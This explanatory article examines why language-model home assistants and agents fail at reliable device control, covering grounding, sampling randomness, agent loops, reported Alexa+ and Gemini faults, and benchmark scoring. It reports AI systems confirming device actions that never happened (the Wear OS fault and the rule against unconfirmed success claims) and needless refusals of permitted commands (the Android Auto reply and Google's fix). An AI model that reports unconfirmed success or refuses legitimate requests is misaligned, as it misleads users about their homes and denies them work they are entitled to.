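# Why language model agents stumble at reliable real-world device control

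## How a spoken request becomes a change in a device

A smart home is a house or flat in which lights, heating, locks and appliances take commands over a network. People control it from a phone or by speaking to a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa or Google Assistant. For about a decade, these assistants compared each request with sentence patterns that programmers had written in advance. Since 2025, Amazon and Google have rebuilt their assistants on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. The rebuilt assistants accept far more phrasings, but they often fail at simple requests that the old ones handled.

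A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when the software around it lets it call tools, which here read and change devices, and returns the results so it can act on them. Whether an agent can reliably dim a lamp depends on the model and many other components. The request "dim the living room light to 40%" passes through nearly all of them.

### The device registry and the device state

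Masood, Vasisht and Gupta work with a home small enough to hold in the head. Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, a study of home control with small models that run locally, give it four devices:

| Device | Operations and accepted values | State at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Living room light | turn on, turn off, set brightness (0–100) | off |
| Living room thermostat | set temperature (16–30 °C) | 21 °C |
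| Balcony light | turn on, turn off, set brightness (0–100) | on, brightness 80 |
| Front door lock | lock, unlock | locked |

The first two columns make up the *device registry*, which lists the home's rooms and devices, the operations each device supports, and the values it accepts. The last column is the *device state*, which is what each device is doing now. The state changes all day, while the registry changes when somebody installs or removes a device.

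Even this home offers nine operations. If every whole-number brightness and temperature counts as a separate command, an agent could issue 223 different commands, and for most requests exactly one of them is right. Masood and colleagues test their system on simulated homes that offer about 140 operations each.

Google keeps this information in Home Graph, a database that stores rooms and devices but holds device states only briefly. Any such record of state can become outdated. Home Assistant, an open-source smart home platform, uses a flag named "assumed_state" for devices whose state it has inferred rather than read, such as a fan that takes infrared commands and sends nothing back. Amazon gives a device maker's software eight seconds to report a state, and lets it send remembered values for a device it cannot reach if it marks the device as unreachable. An agent that ignores the mark will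 treat those old values as current.

### One request, link by link

A speaker in the living room detects its wake word and starts recording. In Home Assistant's *Assist pipelines*, three more stages follow: speech to text, intent recognition (working out what the user wants) and text to speech. Each stage has its own error codes, including one for a wake word that never came and one for a recording that yielded no text, but no code covers a wrong transcript. If the software transcribes "40%" as "14%", the later stages receive only the text and treat it as a valid request.

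The software then has to turn the text into a command. It first works out what kind of change the user wants, in this case an immediate change of brightness to a stated value. Then it chooses from the registry, a choice Masood and colleagues divide into room, device within the room, and operation on the device. The result is `living_room.light.set_brightness(40)`. Linking the words of a request to particular devices and values is called *grounding*, and it can go wrong at every step. The software may pick the balcony light, switch the lamp on without setting the brightness, or mistake "to 40%" for "by 40%", which is a different command on Alexa.

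The living room light in the example is also off, and people do not usually dim a light that is off. Amazon's *Alexa.BrightnessController* handles this with a rule that the lamp comes on at the requested level. Matter, an industry standard that lets devices from different makers communicate, has two commands, MoveToLevel and MoveToLevelWithOnOff. The room may stay dark if the agent chooses MoveToLevel, because only MoveToLevelWithOnOff also controls the on/off switch.

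The command then goes to the lamp, often through a hub in the home or the manufacturer's servers, and its form may change on the way. The registry records brightness on a scale from 0 to 100. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a home simulator modelled on Matter, uses levels from 0 to 254 for a dimmable light, so 40% becomes 0.40 × 254 = 101.6, which rounds to 102. Converted back, 102 is 40.2%. If a program later checks for exactly 40%, it will report a fault even though the lamp is working correctly.

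Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Interaction Model and interaction types* uses a door lock to illustrate the messages. The controller sends a request that names the command, and the lock returns a response marked SUCCESS. To unlock the door, the controller must first open a short time window, five seconds in Nordic's example, so an attacker cannot intercept the message and replay it while the owner is away.

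A request can fail in many ways at the device or the maker's server. Amazon's *Alexa.ErrorResponse* has codes for a device that is offline, busy with another action, physically stuck or low on battery. Another code covers a device that the customer removed without Alexa receiving the update. Amazon's *Guide to eliminating 5 common Alexa Smart Home skill errors* (2024) includes unreachable devices and late responses from the maker's server among the common faults.

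When the lamp does acknowledge the command, Amazon's rule is that success means the device has completed the action. But a system may check the result before the action is complete. Seo and colleagues ran 50 simulated requests in which the user only hinted at the wanted change, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44% of them. Some requests failed because the model had told lights to fade over two or three seconds, while the simulator checked the brightness immediately. When the simulator waited three seconds before checking, the success rate rose to 62%.

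The last step is the spoken reply. Home Assistant's older method inserts the device name and brightness from the request into a fixed sentence, so the reply repeats what the user asked for rather than reporting a measurement of the lamp. A language model generates its own reply, which can report a success that never happened. To prevent this, Seo and colleagues included a rule in their instructions to the models: "Never claim successful operations without confirmation."

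Small failure rates add up over the steps of a spoken request. Suppose transcription, interpretation, choice of command, delivery, execution and reply each succeed 99% of the time, independently of one another. All six then succeed together 0.99⁶ = 94.1% of the time, so a household that gives twenty commands a day would see more than one failure a day on average.

### Templates and generated commands

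The older method is *intent matching*, in which a programmer writes templates with slots and the software looks for one that fits the whole request. One template in Home Assistant's *Template sentence syntax* is `set [the] {name} brightness to {brightness} percent`. The word in square brackets is optional, the first slot takes a device name, and the second takes a number from 0 to 100. "Set the living room light brightness to 40 percent" fits, and the slots supply everything the command needs. "Dim the living room light to 40%" means the same thing but doesn't fit, so the user hears a stock apology unless somebody has written another template for "dim". The user also hears the apology after asking for 150 percent, because that number is outside the slot's range.

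Each template matches only a small set of sentences. Home Assistant's *Recognizing intents from user input* gives the template `(turn | switch) on [the] {area} lights`. With two verbs, an optional "the" and two areas, the living room and the balcony, it covers 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sentences. Programmers cover more by listing synonyms and words to skip, such as "please", but they still have to anticipate each phrasing. The advantage is predictability. As long as the templates and the registry stay the same, a sentence always produces the same command, a tester can work through what the software accepts, and the software usually refuses an unfamiliar request.

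A language model writes the command itself, so nobody has to write the sentences in advance. Its prompt, the text it receives, contains the registry, the current state and the request. Masood and colleagues tried this for their four-device home with three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of small models from Alibaba. All three wrote the right command for "dim the balcony light to 50%". For "good night, secure the front door", which a template writer could easily miss, all three identified the lock as the target, but none wrote the correct command. The two smaller models wrote calls in a form the lock does not accept, and the largest wrote an unlock command followed by a lock command.

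Larger models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they still make some. Seo and colleagues tested 18 models of the 2025 generation and earlier, and the best failed 12% of explicit requests that the home could carry out. Software can restrict the model to valid commands, which prevents malformed calls but not misunderstandings.

Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* describes a way to combine the two methods. The template matcher tries each request first and passes only those it cannot match to the language model. It handles "Turn on the kitchen light" itself but passes on "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" This keeps common commands fast and repeatable, though a user may not know which part of the system answered.

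### Why the same words can give different commands

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The *temperature* T controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens.

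If a user says "make it a bit warmer" with the thermostat at 21 °C, a model with sampling temperature T = 1 might choose 22 with probability 0.70, 23 with probability 0.20 and 24 with probability 0.10. Two identical requests would then produce the same setting with probability 0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.54, and different settings 46% of the time. Lowering T to 0.5 squares the three probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The two settings would then differ about 17% of the time.

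As the sampling temperature T approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which removes most of the variation in the output. Some variation remains because the prompt includes the device state and perhaps the earlier conversation, so the same spoken words appear in a different prompt each time. On shared servers, tiny rounding differences can also change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked. A request to dim the light to 40% is less affected than "a bit warmer" because the user has supplied the number, but the model still has to choose the device and the operation.

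### The agent loop

An agent works in rounds, so it can correct mistakes along the way, while a model that writes one command and stops has to get it right the first time. In SimuHome, each round consists of a thought (a short piece of written reasoning), an action (one tool call) and an observation (whatever the tool returns), which the agent uses in its next thought. For the living room light, the agent might first call a tool that lists the devices in the room. A second call returns the lamp's functions and shows that it is off, and a third sends the brightness command. If that command returns an error, the agent can switch the lamp on and try again before it gives its answer.

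Seo and colleagues found that in over 40% of the explicit requests that succeeded, the agent had first made an invalid call and then used the error message to recover. Without the loop, the agent would have had only one attempt, and all of these requests would have failed. The loop helps only when a mistake produces an error message, and a command that reaches the wrong lamp still returns SUCCESS.

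Home Assistant provides a similar loop for the language models its users connect. The model can reach only the devices the user has exposed to the assistant. The software checks the arguments of each call against a declared format and returns failures to the model as text. In the platform's example code, the loop stops after ten rounds.

### How device control differs from text tasks

Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter can read the draft before sending it, but a device acts on a command before anyone has reviewed it, and the effect can last after the command is reversed. In SimuHome's temperature model, when no device is heating or cooling a room, the gap between the room's temperature and its resting value shrinks by 0.02% per second, so half of any surplus warmth remains after ln 2 / 0.0002 ≈ 3,470 seconds, or 58 minutes. An agent that heats the living room by mistake can set the thermostat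 back to 21 °C at once, but the room will still be too warm an hour later. The model's constants are simplifications, not measurements of real rooms, but real rooms also cool slowly. Some effects can't be reversed at all. If an agent opens the front door at night, locking it again doesn't undo anything that happened while it was open.

People use wall switches, timers fire, and a second member of the household gives their own instruction, so the home may change between the agent's first tool call and its third, whereas a document being edited mostly stays as the model left it. In Nordic's door lock example, someone opens the door by hand, and the lock sends a report to every controller that has subscribed to its state. A controller without a subscription continues to record the door as locked until it next queries the lock.

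People compare a voice command with a wall switch, which works at once, but each round of the agent's loop adds the delay of another model call. In SimuHome, GPT-4.1 took 22.9 seconds on average over the explicit requests, and GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before it acts, took 78.6. Most people will have repeated the command or walked over to the switch well before then, when the agent's command may still not have reached the device.

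## What happened when Amazon and Google rebuilt their home assistants on language models

Amazon opened a public trial of its rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, in 2025. On 28 October that year, Google began a US trial of Gemini for Home, which replaces Google Assistant. Both can carry out several actions from one sentence, but reviewers and users found them slower than the assistants they replaced.

### Alexa+

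Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart home products for the technology news site The Verge, had used Alexa+ for some months by September 2025. She reported in *Alexa Plus is smarter* that one spoken sentence could now dim the lights, turn down the thermostat, lock the front door and set a reminder. Lights and thermostats responded fast enough, but some other requests took up to 15 seconds.

The old Alexa had carried out the command "Turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes", but Alexa+ was unreliable when Tuohy tried it about a dozen times. Sometimes it replied that it had to create a *routine*, a saved set of actions, and then never ran the routine. At other times it turned the fan on and never turned it off, which does little harm with a fan but could be dangerous with a heater.

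In December Tuohy wrote a follow-up essay for The Verge, reposted by Digitpatrox as *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025). Since the upgrade, Alexa+ had failed to run Tuohy's coffee machine routine reliably, and it gave a different reason almost every time. The old assistants nearly always turned on the lights if the user said the exact device name, Tuohy wrote. Tuohy still picked Alexa+ as the smart home software of the year, partly because it could act on a request such as "I want it dimmer in here and warmer".

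In February 2026, Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States, free to Prime members and $19.99 a month for others (Amazon, 2026). Gizmodo's *New Voice Assistants Are Officially a Whiff (for Now)* described Reddit threads that week full of complaints about slow and inaccurate responses. Staff at AppleInsider were mostly positive, and TechRadar noticed that people who liked Alexa+ often mentioned its home control. In a review from the trial period, Consumer Reports had called it "a big step forward" with an occasional "weird glitch". In August 2026, however, Forkast reported that Consumer Reports found the controls still buggy and the companion app slower than Apple's, Google's and Samsung's.

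These opinions can all be accurate, because the new assistant helps a lot with long, loosely worded requests but offers little to someone who says the same three sentences every morning and notices each failure.

### Gemini for Home

At launch, Google said that Gemini for Home supported every action Google Assistant could perform, though it might respond differently. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a home that switched to Gemini could not switch back. Android Authority's *Survey reveals Google Home's Gemini rollout misses the mark* (2025) found in November that most readers were still waiting for the update and that those who had it were unimpressed. A month later, the site's *Gemini for Home feels like a big downgrade* (2025) described a video in which Gemini on a Google speaker failed several commands that Gemini on a phone handled.

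Google's release notes for 2026 partly record what had been going wrong. On 2 March Google (2026) announced that "turn off the kitchen" would now affect only the lights, which implies that it had been switching off other devices too. For people with two homes, "turn off all lights" would apply only to the home they were in. A lamp named "Table Glow" would now respond to "turn on the lights", because the software now used the manufacturer's description of the device as well as its name. In April Google stopped other home commands from interfering with routines, and in May it fixed mix-ups between morning and evening in alarms.

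The notes also list speed gains of up to 40% less delay on common commands in March and up to 1.5 seconds saved in April. Both figures are best cases, and the notes don't give a starting time, so readers can't work out how long a typical command took before or after the changes.

Reviewers disagreed about Gemini, as they had about Alexa+. Early in 2026, one Android Authority writer usually waited only a couple of seconds for a response and found that acceptable for a more capable assistant. That spring, another writer at the site called Gemini slow and unpredictable in *I just got Gemini on my Google Home and Nest speakers* and wanted a refund.

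### The watch fault

On 4 September 2026, *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) reported that dozens of people on Reddit had found Gemini confirming actions that never happened. They had asked it to operate lights, air conditioning or a robot vacuum from smartwatches that run Google's Wear OS. The reports came mostly from owners of Google's own Pixel Watch, with some from Galaxy and OnePlus owners.

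Gemini could still control the same kinds of device from a phone or a speaker, and the Google Home app worked on the watch. That suggests the devices and their connections were working and the fault lay between Gemini on the watch and the home. An error message would have prompted people to use their phones, but a false confirmation gives them no reason to check. This is worst for someone who is out and believes the air conditioning is off. Software can catch a false confirmation by reading the device's state afterwards.

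Google later said it had fixed the fault, according to *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026). By then, some drivers who had used Gemini to control their homes from the car for months had a different problem. Gemini now replied that it "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving". Nobody outside Google knew whether this was a bug or a deliberate change, but these users at least knew that their command had failed.

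In the same month, a fault appeared in Gemini Live, a mode for longer conversations that Google sells by subscription. On some devices the microphone picked up Gemini's own voice, as Keverenge reported in *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?* (2026). The software treated its own confirmation of a timer as a new request and set a second timer. Google acknowledged the bug and began releasing improvements.

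### The autumn repairs

Google issued several rounds of fixes in October and November 2026. *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026) describes the late October round, which dealt with speakers that apologised for not understanding when nobody had spoken. That round also corrected alarms that the software had set to zero volume.

On 12 November Google promised better handling of complex commands and fewer needless refusals. Gemini could now ask which device the user meant when several matched. The update also fixed rare cases in which Gemini had not actually set a sleep timer (Keverenge, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, 2026). By 25 November Google had extended faster responses for common home commands to everyone in the trial. It had also fixed a fault that made Gemini lose track of the conversation, so that "turn the living room lights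 back on" could fail just after the user had turned them off (Keverenge, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes*, 2026).

*Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) described a Reddit user who had put off switching and expected it to go badly, but was impressed by how quickly the lights responded. Another user, who had switched a year earlier, said the latest update had taken the devices "from unusable to usable". Others in the same discussion still complained of mistakes and inconsistency. Most of the praise was for speed, which makes an assistant more pleasant to use but doesn't make it more likely to choose the right device.

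Other faults appeared in the same weeks. *Gemini for Home is botching simple Spotify requests* (Steele, 2026) describes several cases, including one in mid-November when a user asked for the song "Yellow Submarine" and got an album with a similar name. An update in August was supposed to have improved recognition of songs and artists. Google plans to retire Google Assistant on 2 August 2027, and the remaining users will then have to switch.

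### Competing explanations

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Tuohy that much of the trouble comes from the language models themselves. He said that their output is random and that they have to write out each command in full, which gives them more chances to make a mistake than template matching did. The bathroom fan needs one command to start it and another to stop it 15 minutes later. If the model wrote the first correctly but left out the second, the result would be what Tuohy saw. Tuohy suspected either this kind of mistake or a command missing from the set available to Alexa+.

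Riedl accepts that companies can remove most of the randomness, but they also want the same assistant to chat and make up bedtime stories. He says nobody has worked out how to train a model to be precise or inventive at the right times.

One way round this is to divide the work among several models, though Tuohy blames this division for some of the inconsistency. Anish Kattukaran, head of product at Google Home and Nest, told Tuohy that a tightly constrained version of Gemini ran the home in 2025, alongside the more powerful Gemini Live. Google wanted Gemini Live to take over everything eventually. Amazon also uses several models. What seems to be one assistant may therefore behave differently depending on which model responds, but few of the reported faults can be traced to a handover between models. The duplicate timers in Gemini Live, for example, came from a microphone picking up the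 speaker.

Tuohy also argues that the old and new technologies did not fit together, so the companies discarded systems that had worked and built new ones. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices division, told Tuohy that Alexa+ has an entirely new architecture. On this view, the companies lost years of small adjustments that had made simple commands dependable. Google's repairs of March 2026 fit this view, since they concern what "the kitchen" covers and which devices count as lamps. So does a fault from July 2026, when Gemini answered people instead of broadcasting their messages to the other speakers in the house. Mitchell explained in *Google Is Fixing a Gemini Bug That Breaks Home Broadcasts* (2026) that Google Assistant had simply looked for the word "broadcast". If lost integration work is the main cause, the failures should become rare as engineers redo that work, but if Riedl is right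 about the models, some failures will remain however many faults the engineers fix.

Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Tuohy that technology companies tend to release a product quickly, then collect data and improve it while users struggle with it for a few years. Google's message to people joining its Australian trial in April 2026 partly supports this, since Google called them "a crucial part of building it" (*Try the new Gemini for Home voice assistant*, 2026). According to 9to5Mac, Amazon executives admitted in 2025 that Alexa+ still had "edges to sand". Apple moved more slowly with Siri. It reportedly scrapped a first attempt to join the old system to a generative model, and it had still not released the full new version when Alexa+ opened to all American users in February 2026. Jain thinks the new assistants will never match the old ones for accuracy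 on simple commands, and that what matters is whether their wider abilities make up for it.

Amazon uses the language model to interpret the request, then passes the work to "experts", its name for groups of conventional systems and instructions that each handle one type of task. Panay said that Amazon had worked hard to make Alexa+ predictable and to prevent it from inventing actions. As of September 2025, Tuohy had seen no unrequested actions, such as a door unlocking by itself. The design may have prevented that kind of failure, but it did not make control of the fan or the coffee machine reliable.

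In its release notes, Google attributes many "offline" messages and slow responses to hidden errors in connections to other companies' devices. Those companies can now monitor the errors. Bad connections do cause failures, but the old assistants also depended on device makers' servers, so bad connections alone cannot explain why a command stopped working when a household changed assistants.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate from this record

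People are more likely to post about an assistant that fails than one that works, and journalists look for faults that affect many readers, so forum posts and news stories are a poor guide to how often the assistants fail. If a million homes each give twenty commands a day and 99.9% of the commands succeed, 20,000 still fail every day, which is enough to fill a forum with complaints. At a 95% success rate, a million would fail every day, and the forum might look much the same. Google also publishes frequent release notes, which Android Authority follows closely, so a longer list of faults for Gemini does not show that it is less reliable than Alexa+.

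Reader polls have the same weakness. Horne's article included a poll on Gemini in Android Auto that drew 598 votes. Of those who voted, 5% loved it, 29% found it too chatty and unreliable, and 18% had gone back to Google Assistant. The voters had opened an article about Gemini failing and then chosen to vote, and the question covered everything Gemini does in a car.

Google removed features from Assistant in 2024 and 2025, which also complicates comparisons with the old assistants. Someone who compares Gemini with the Assistant of 2025 is using a lower standard than someone who remembers the Assistant of 2022. Steele reports that some users believe Google made Assistant worse on purpose so that Gemini would look better, but the removals do not prove that motive.

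Amazon and Google could settle much of this with their own data, but neither appears to publish the share of spoken home commands that succeed. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) reports that customers engage with Alexa two to three times more than before. That shows interest, but people also engage more when they have to repeat a request.

Google sets a target for companies whose devices connect to its platform: at least 99.5% of the commands and state queries sent to their servers should succeed, partly so that its assistant does not confirm commands that failed. At that rate, a household that gives twenty commands a day would still see a failure about every ten days. Google shows each company its own results on a private dashboard, along with the accuracy of the device states that Google has stored (Google, 2025). These measurements begin only after Google's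 software has chosen a command, so turning on the wrong lamp counts as a success.

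## Defining success and measuring it

Researchers who test home agents decide the right result in advance, so turning on the wrong lamp counts as a failure. They mostly use simulated homes, where a program can inspect every device afterwards. An agent's score still depends on how they define success, and the same response can score 0 on one measure and 0.8 on another.

### Scoring one request

Suppose someone in the four-device home says "turn on the living room light, dim it to 40%, set the heating to 19, turn off the balcony light and lock the front door". The request has five parts, and each needs one command. The agent gets four right but sets the thermostat to 20 °C.

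*Exact match* counts a request as correct only if every part is correct, so this agent scores 0. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *HomeBench*, a test of home control, use exact match as their success rate. They also report *F1*, which gives partial credit by combining two fractions:

- precision P = correct commands ÷ commands the agent issued = 4/5 = 0.8
- recall R = correct commands ÷ commands the request needed = 4/5 = 0.8
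- F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = (2 × 0.8 × 0.8)/1.6 = 0.8

The gap between F1 and exact match grows with the length of the request. On long requests that mixed possible and impossible parts, OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model Li and colleagues tested, had an F1 of 85.6% but an exact match of 38.5%. These requests averaged 6.2 operations. If each operation had an independent 85.6% chance of being right, all of them would be right 0.856^6.2 = 38% of the time, so scattered single mistakes are enough to explain the gap.

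F1 measures how close the agent came to carrying out the request, but it treats all mistakes alike. Suppose a request has five parts, and the agent gets four right but sets the room one degree too warm. Precision and recall are both 4/5, so F1 is 0.80. If the agent instead carries out all five parts correctly but adds a command that unlocks the front door, precision is 5/6 and recall is 1, so F1 rises to 0.91, even though the unlocked door is the worse mistake.

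A *final-state check* examines the state of the home after the agent has acted, instead of comparing commands. The front door in the example was already locked, so an agent that leaves out the lock command fails on exact match but passes a final-state check. The check also doesn't penalize harmless differences in wording. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o requested the right heating mode but put quotation marks around its name, which counted as an error. Formatting mistakes made up about a third of GPT-4o's errors.

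The check has to cover devices the request did not mention, because otherwise an agent could pass "turn off the living room light" by turning off every light in the house. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, requires all other devices to stay unchanged. SimuHome compares the state of the home with a goal set for particular devices or room conditions. It also requires the agent to have looked up what is in the room, so a lucky guess does not count.

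Even a thorough check of the final state misses what happened along the way. An agent could open the front door, notice the mistake, lock it again and still pass. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), a test of in-car assistants, therefore checks the state after each of the assistant's turns. It penalises a wrong action even if the agent later corrects it, since an unexpected movement or light could distract the driver. *Policy as Code* (2026) explains that the test software can do this because it runs every tool call itself.

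Answering a question or refusing a request doesn't change the state of any device, so both SimuHome and *SMH-Bench* use a second language model to judge these responses. SimuHome runs its judge three times and takes the majority verdict. The judge in *SMH-Bench*, GPT-5, agreed with human reviewers on 98% of 200 sampled cases. Disagreement on 2% matters little while agents fail 15% of the tasks, but it would be too much to reliably distinguish an agent that succeeds 98% of the time from one that succeeds 99%.

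### Three benchmarks for home agents

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Simulated homes | Models | Best score on single explicit commands | Best overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeBench | 17,366 | 100 homes, each with at least 47 devices | 13 | 83.8% | 74.4% |
| SimuHome | 600 | Varied layouts, 17 types of device | 18 | 88% | none given |
| *SMH-Bench* | 1,100 | From a handful of devices to 135 | 13 | 95.3% | 85.2% |

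The columns of scores don't show progress from one benchmark to the next, because the tasks, the models and the scoring all differ.

To build HomeBench, Li and colleagues listed the commands that each virtual home would accept and had GPT-3.5 turn them into spoken-style instructions. They also made impossible instructions, which name devices or functions that the home doesn't have. HomeBench has more than 170,000 instructions, most of them for training models. Each tested model receives a text description of the devices, their states and their operations, then writes all its commands in one attempt. HomeBench therefore measures how well a model interprets instructions, but not whether it can recover from errors.

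About 63% of the test instructions contain at least one part that the home cannot carry out. That is surely a far higher share than in any household, so the overall score is a poor estimate of everyday performance. The scores in the table come from prompts with four worked examples. Without those examples, o3-mini scored only 27.6% on instructions for a single command that the home could carry out, partly because models then often write commands in the wrong format.

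SimuHome has the feedback that HomeBench lacks, and it updates temperature, light, humidity and air quality every tenth of a second. The same actions from the same starting point always produce the same result, so every model faces identical conditions. Seo and colleagues divided six kinds of request into possible and impossible versions, and wrote 50 tasks for each of the 12 resulting categories. The main test doesn't cover requests that depend on an earlier conversation or on remembered preferences.

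Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with downloadable weights, scored highest on explicit commands, completing 44 of the 50 tasks (88%). GPT-5.1 completed 43. A difference of one task is far too small to show which model is better at controlling a home.

*SMH-Bench*, from June 2026, covers the widest range of requests. It includes single commands, requests for several devices, vague complaints, standing rules, follow-up remarks, remembered preferences and questions about the home. Its largest home has 135 devices in 31 rooms. The researchers tested each model both with a full description of the home, to which it gave a single answer, and as an agent that had to look up devices with tools.

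Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest scores in both columns of the table, but under different conditions. It scored 95.3% on single commands when it received the full description, and 85.2% overall when it used tools. With tools, it scored 94.0% on single commands. Standing rules were its weakest category.

The overall figure also depends on the mix of tasks, and only 150 of the 1,100 tasks are single commands. With tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 94.0% on single commands and 83.8% on everything else. In a household where four in five requests are single commands, its expected success rate would be 0.8 × 94.0 + 0.2 × 83.8 = 92%.

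Unlike SimuHome, *SMH-Bench* does not simulate the gradual warming or cooling of a room. A valid command changes a device's recorded values at once. GPT-5 wrote the tasks and judged some of the answers, although people reviewed every task. The data and code were unreleased when the paper appeared, so outsiders could not yet check the results. All three sets of scores date from June 2026 or earlier, and newer models may well do better.

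### What a success rate means in daily use

The table shows what different success rates mean for a household that gives 20 commands a day, if commands succeed or fail independently.

| Success rate | Average failures per week | Chance of a week without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 21 | practically zero |
| 95% | 7 | less than 0.1% |
| 99% | 1.4 | 24% |
| 99.9% | 0.14 | 87% |

Requests with several steps are harder to get right. If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. To get the whole request right 95% of the time, the agent would need to succeed about 99% of the time on each step. In practice, steps are not fully independent. For example, an agent that mistakes the room will get every step wrong. When failures cluster in the same requests, more requests succeed completely than the formula predicts for the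 same per-step success rate.

A small test cannot show whether an agent has reached 99%. Suppose it passes 50 trials out of 50. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − f)^50. Statisticians usually rule out a value of f when it would make the result less likely than 5%, so the limit comes from

(1 − f)^50 = 0.05, which gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058.

An agent that succeeds in all 50 trials could therefore still fail nearly 6% of the time, or more than once a day for this household. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit (3/50 = 6%).

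The same calculation gives the number of trials needed to support a claim of 99% reliability. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, its chance of n successes in a row is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The claim therefore needs about 300 trials with no failures, or about 470 with one. A claim of 99.9% needs about 3,000 trials with no failures.

Those trials also have to resemble the requests people actually make. Testing "turn on the kitchen light" three hundred times would show little about how reliably the agent controls the thermostat. And once the company updates the model, the household is using a different product from the one that was tested.

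Benchmark scores have the same uncertainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 143 of 150 single-command tasks in *SMH-Bench*, or 95.3%. By a standard formula, its true success rate on tasks of this kind could be anywhere from about 91% to 98%. A household that gives 20 commands a day could therefore see anywhere from nearly two failures a day to one every two days or so.

### Succeeding every time

A user can't tell from an average success rate whether a command that worked yesterday will work today. Two agents could both average 70%, one by always succeeding at the same 70% of tasks and the other by having a 70% chance on every task. If a tester runs each task three times, the first agent passes all three runs on 70% of the tasks, but the second does so on only about 34% (0.7³).

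*Repeat-run consistency* measures this difference. Pass^3 is the share of tasks that an agent passes in all three runs, and Pass@3 is the share that it passes in at least one of the three. The steady agent scores 70% on both. The erratic agent's Pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³ = 97%, so it would look better than the steady agent if a developer reported only Pass@3.

Kirmayr and colleagues, some of whom work at the carmaker BMW, apply both measures to a car assistant that controls windows, lights, climate and navigation. A language model plays the driver. The assistant has 58 tools and must follow 19 rules, such as never having the high beams and fog lights on together. In their first results, from January 2026, the best model passed an average of 54% of the tasks in all three runs. The gap between the two measures was especially wide for ambiguous requests, where GPT-5 passed 68% of the tasks at least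 once but only 36% every time.

Newer models do somewhat better. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark without any special help, running each task three times. The model passed 75.6% of single runs. It passed 87.7% of the tasks at least once and 59.9% all three times, so on about 28% it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. If every task had carried the same 75.6% chance, the model would have passed only 43% of them all three times, so it is less erratic than its average alone would suggest.

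Measuring consistency can also change which model looks best. On the CAR-bench leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passes 68% of single runs, slightly more than the 67% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude Opus 4.6 passes 58% of the tasks in all three runs, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2, so someone choosing a model for a car or a home would have reason to prefer Claude Opus 4.6. Small differences between single-run scores are also unreliable. In a comparison of four models, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that single-run evaluations changed the models' order 29.3% of the time.

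Wu and colleagues wanted to make agents more consistent without retraining the model. After each round of tests, a second model compares successful runs with failed ones and rewrites a set of short guides, for instance on what to check before operating the lights. The agent loads the guides that fit the current stage of the conversation. With these guides, GPT-5.5 passed 94.5% of the tasks on every attempt, but the researchers had used the same tasks to develop the guides.

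The organisers of a CAR-bench competition also tested the method with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 tasks they had kept secret. With the guides, the agent passed 21 tasks (70%) in all three runs, up from 15 (50%), but it still failed at least once on the other nine. This is better evidence that the guides help with unfamiliar requests, though 30 tasks are too few to say by how much.

The most general study of the subject comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of general research and file-handling problems, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. For a task with success rate p, the consistency score is

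C = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds five times out of five or fails all five times. Four successes give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. The score measures consistency separately from accuracy, so it has to appear next to the success rate, because an agent that always fails would otherwise look excellent.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. The order can matter in a home, where some devices accept a setting only after they have been switched on.

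The same study measured how much rewording a request without changing its meaning reduced accuracy. Some models remained sensitive to rewording, although the newest generally did a little better. This matters in a household because people vary their wording from day to day, and family members phrase the same request differently.

A command that works on 19 evenings out of 20 is harder to deal with than one that never works. People can adapt to a command that never works by rephrasing it or using the wall switch, but they have good reason to stop checking one that usually works. If that command locks the front door at night, it will fail about 18 times a year, and the user will not know on which nights.

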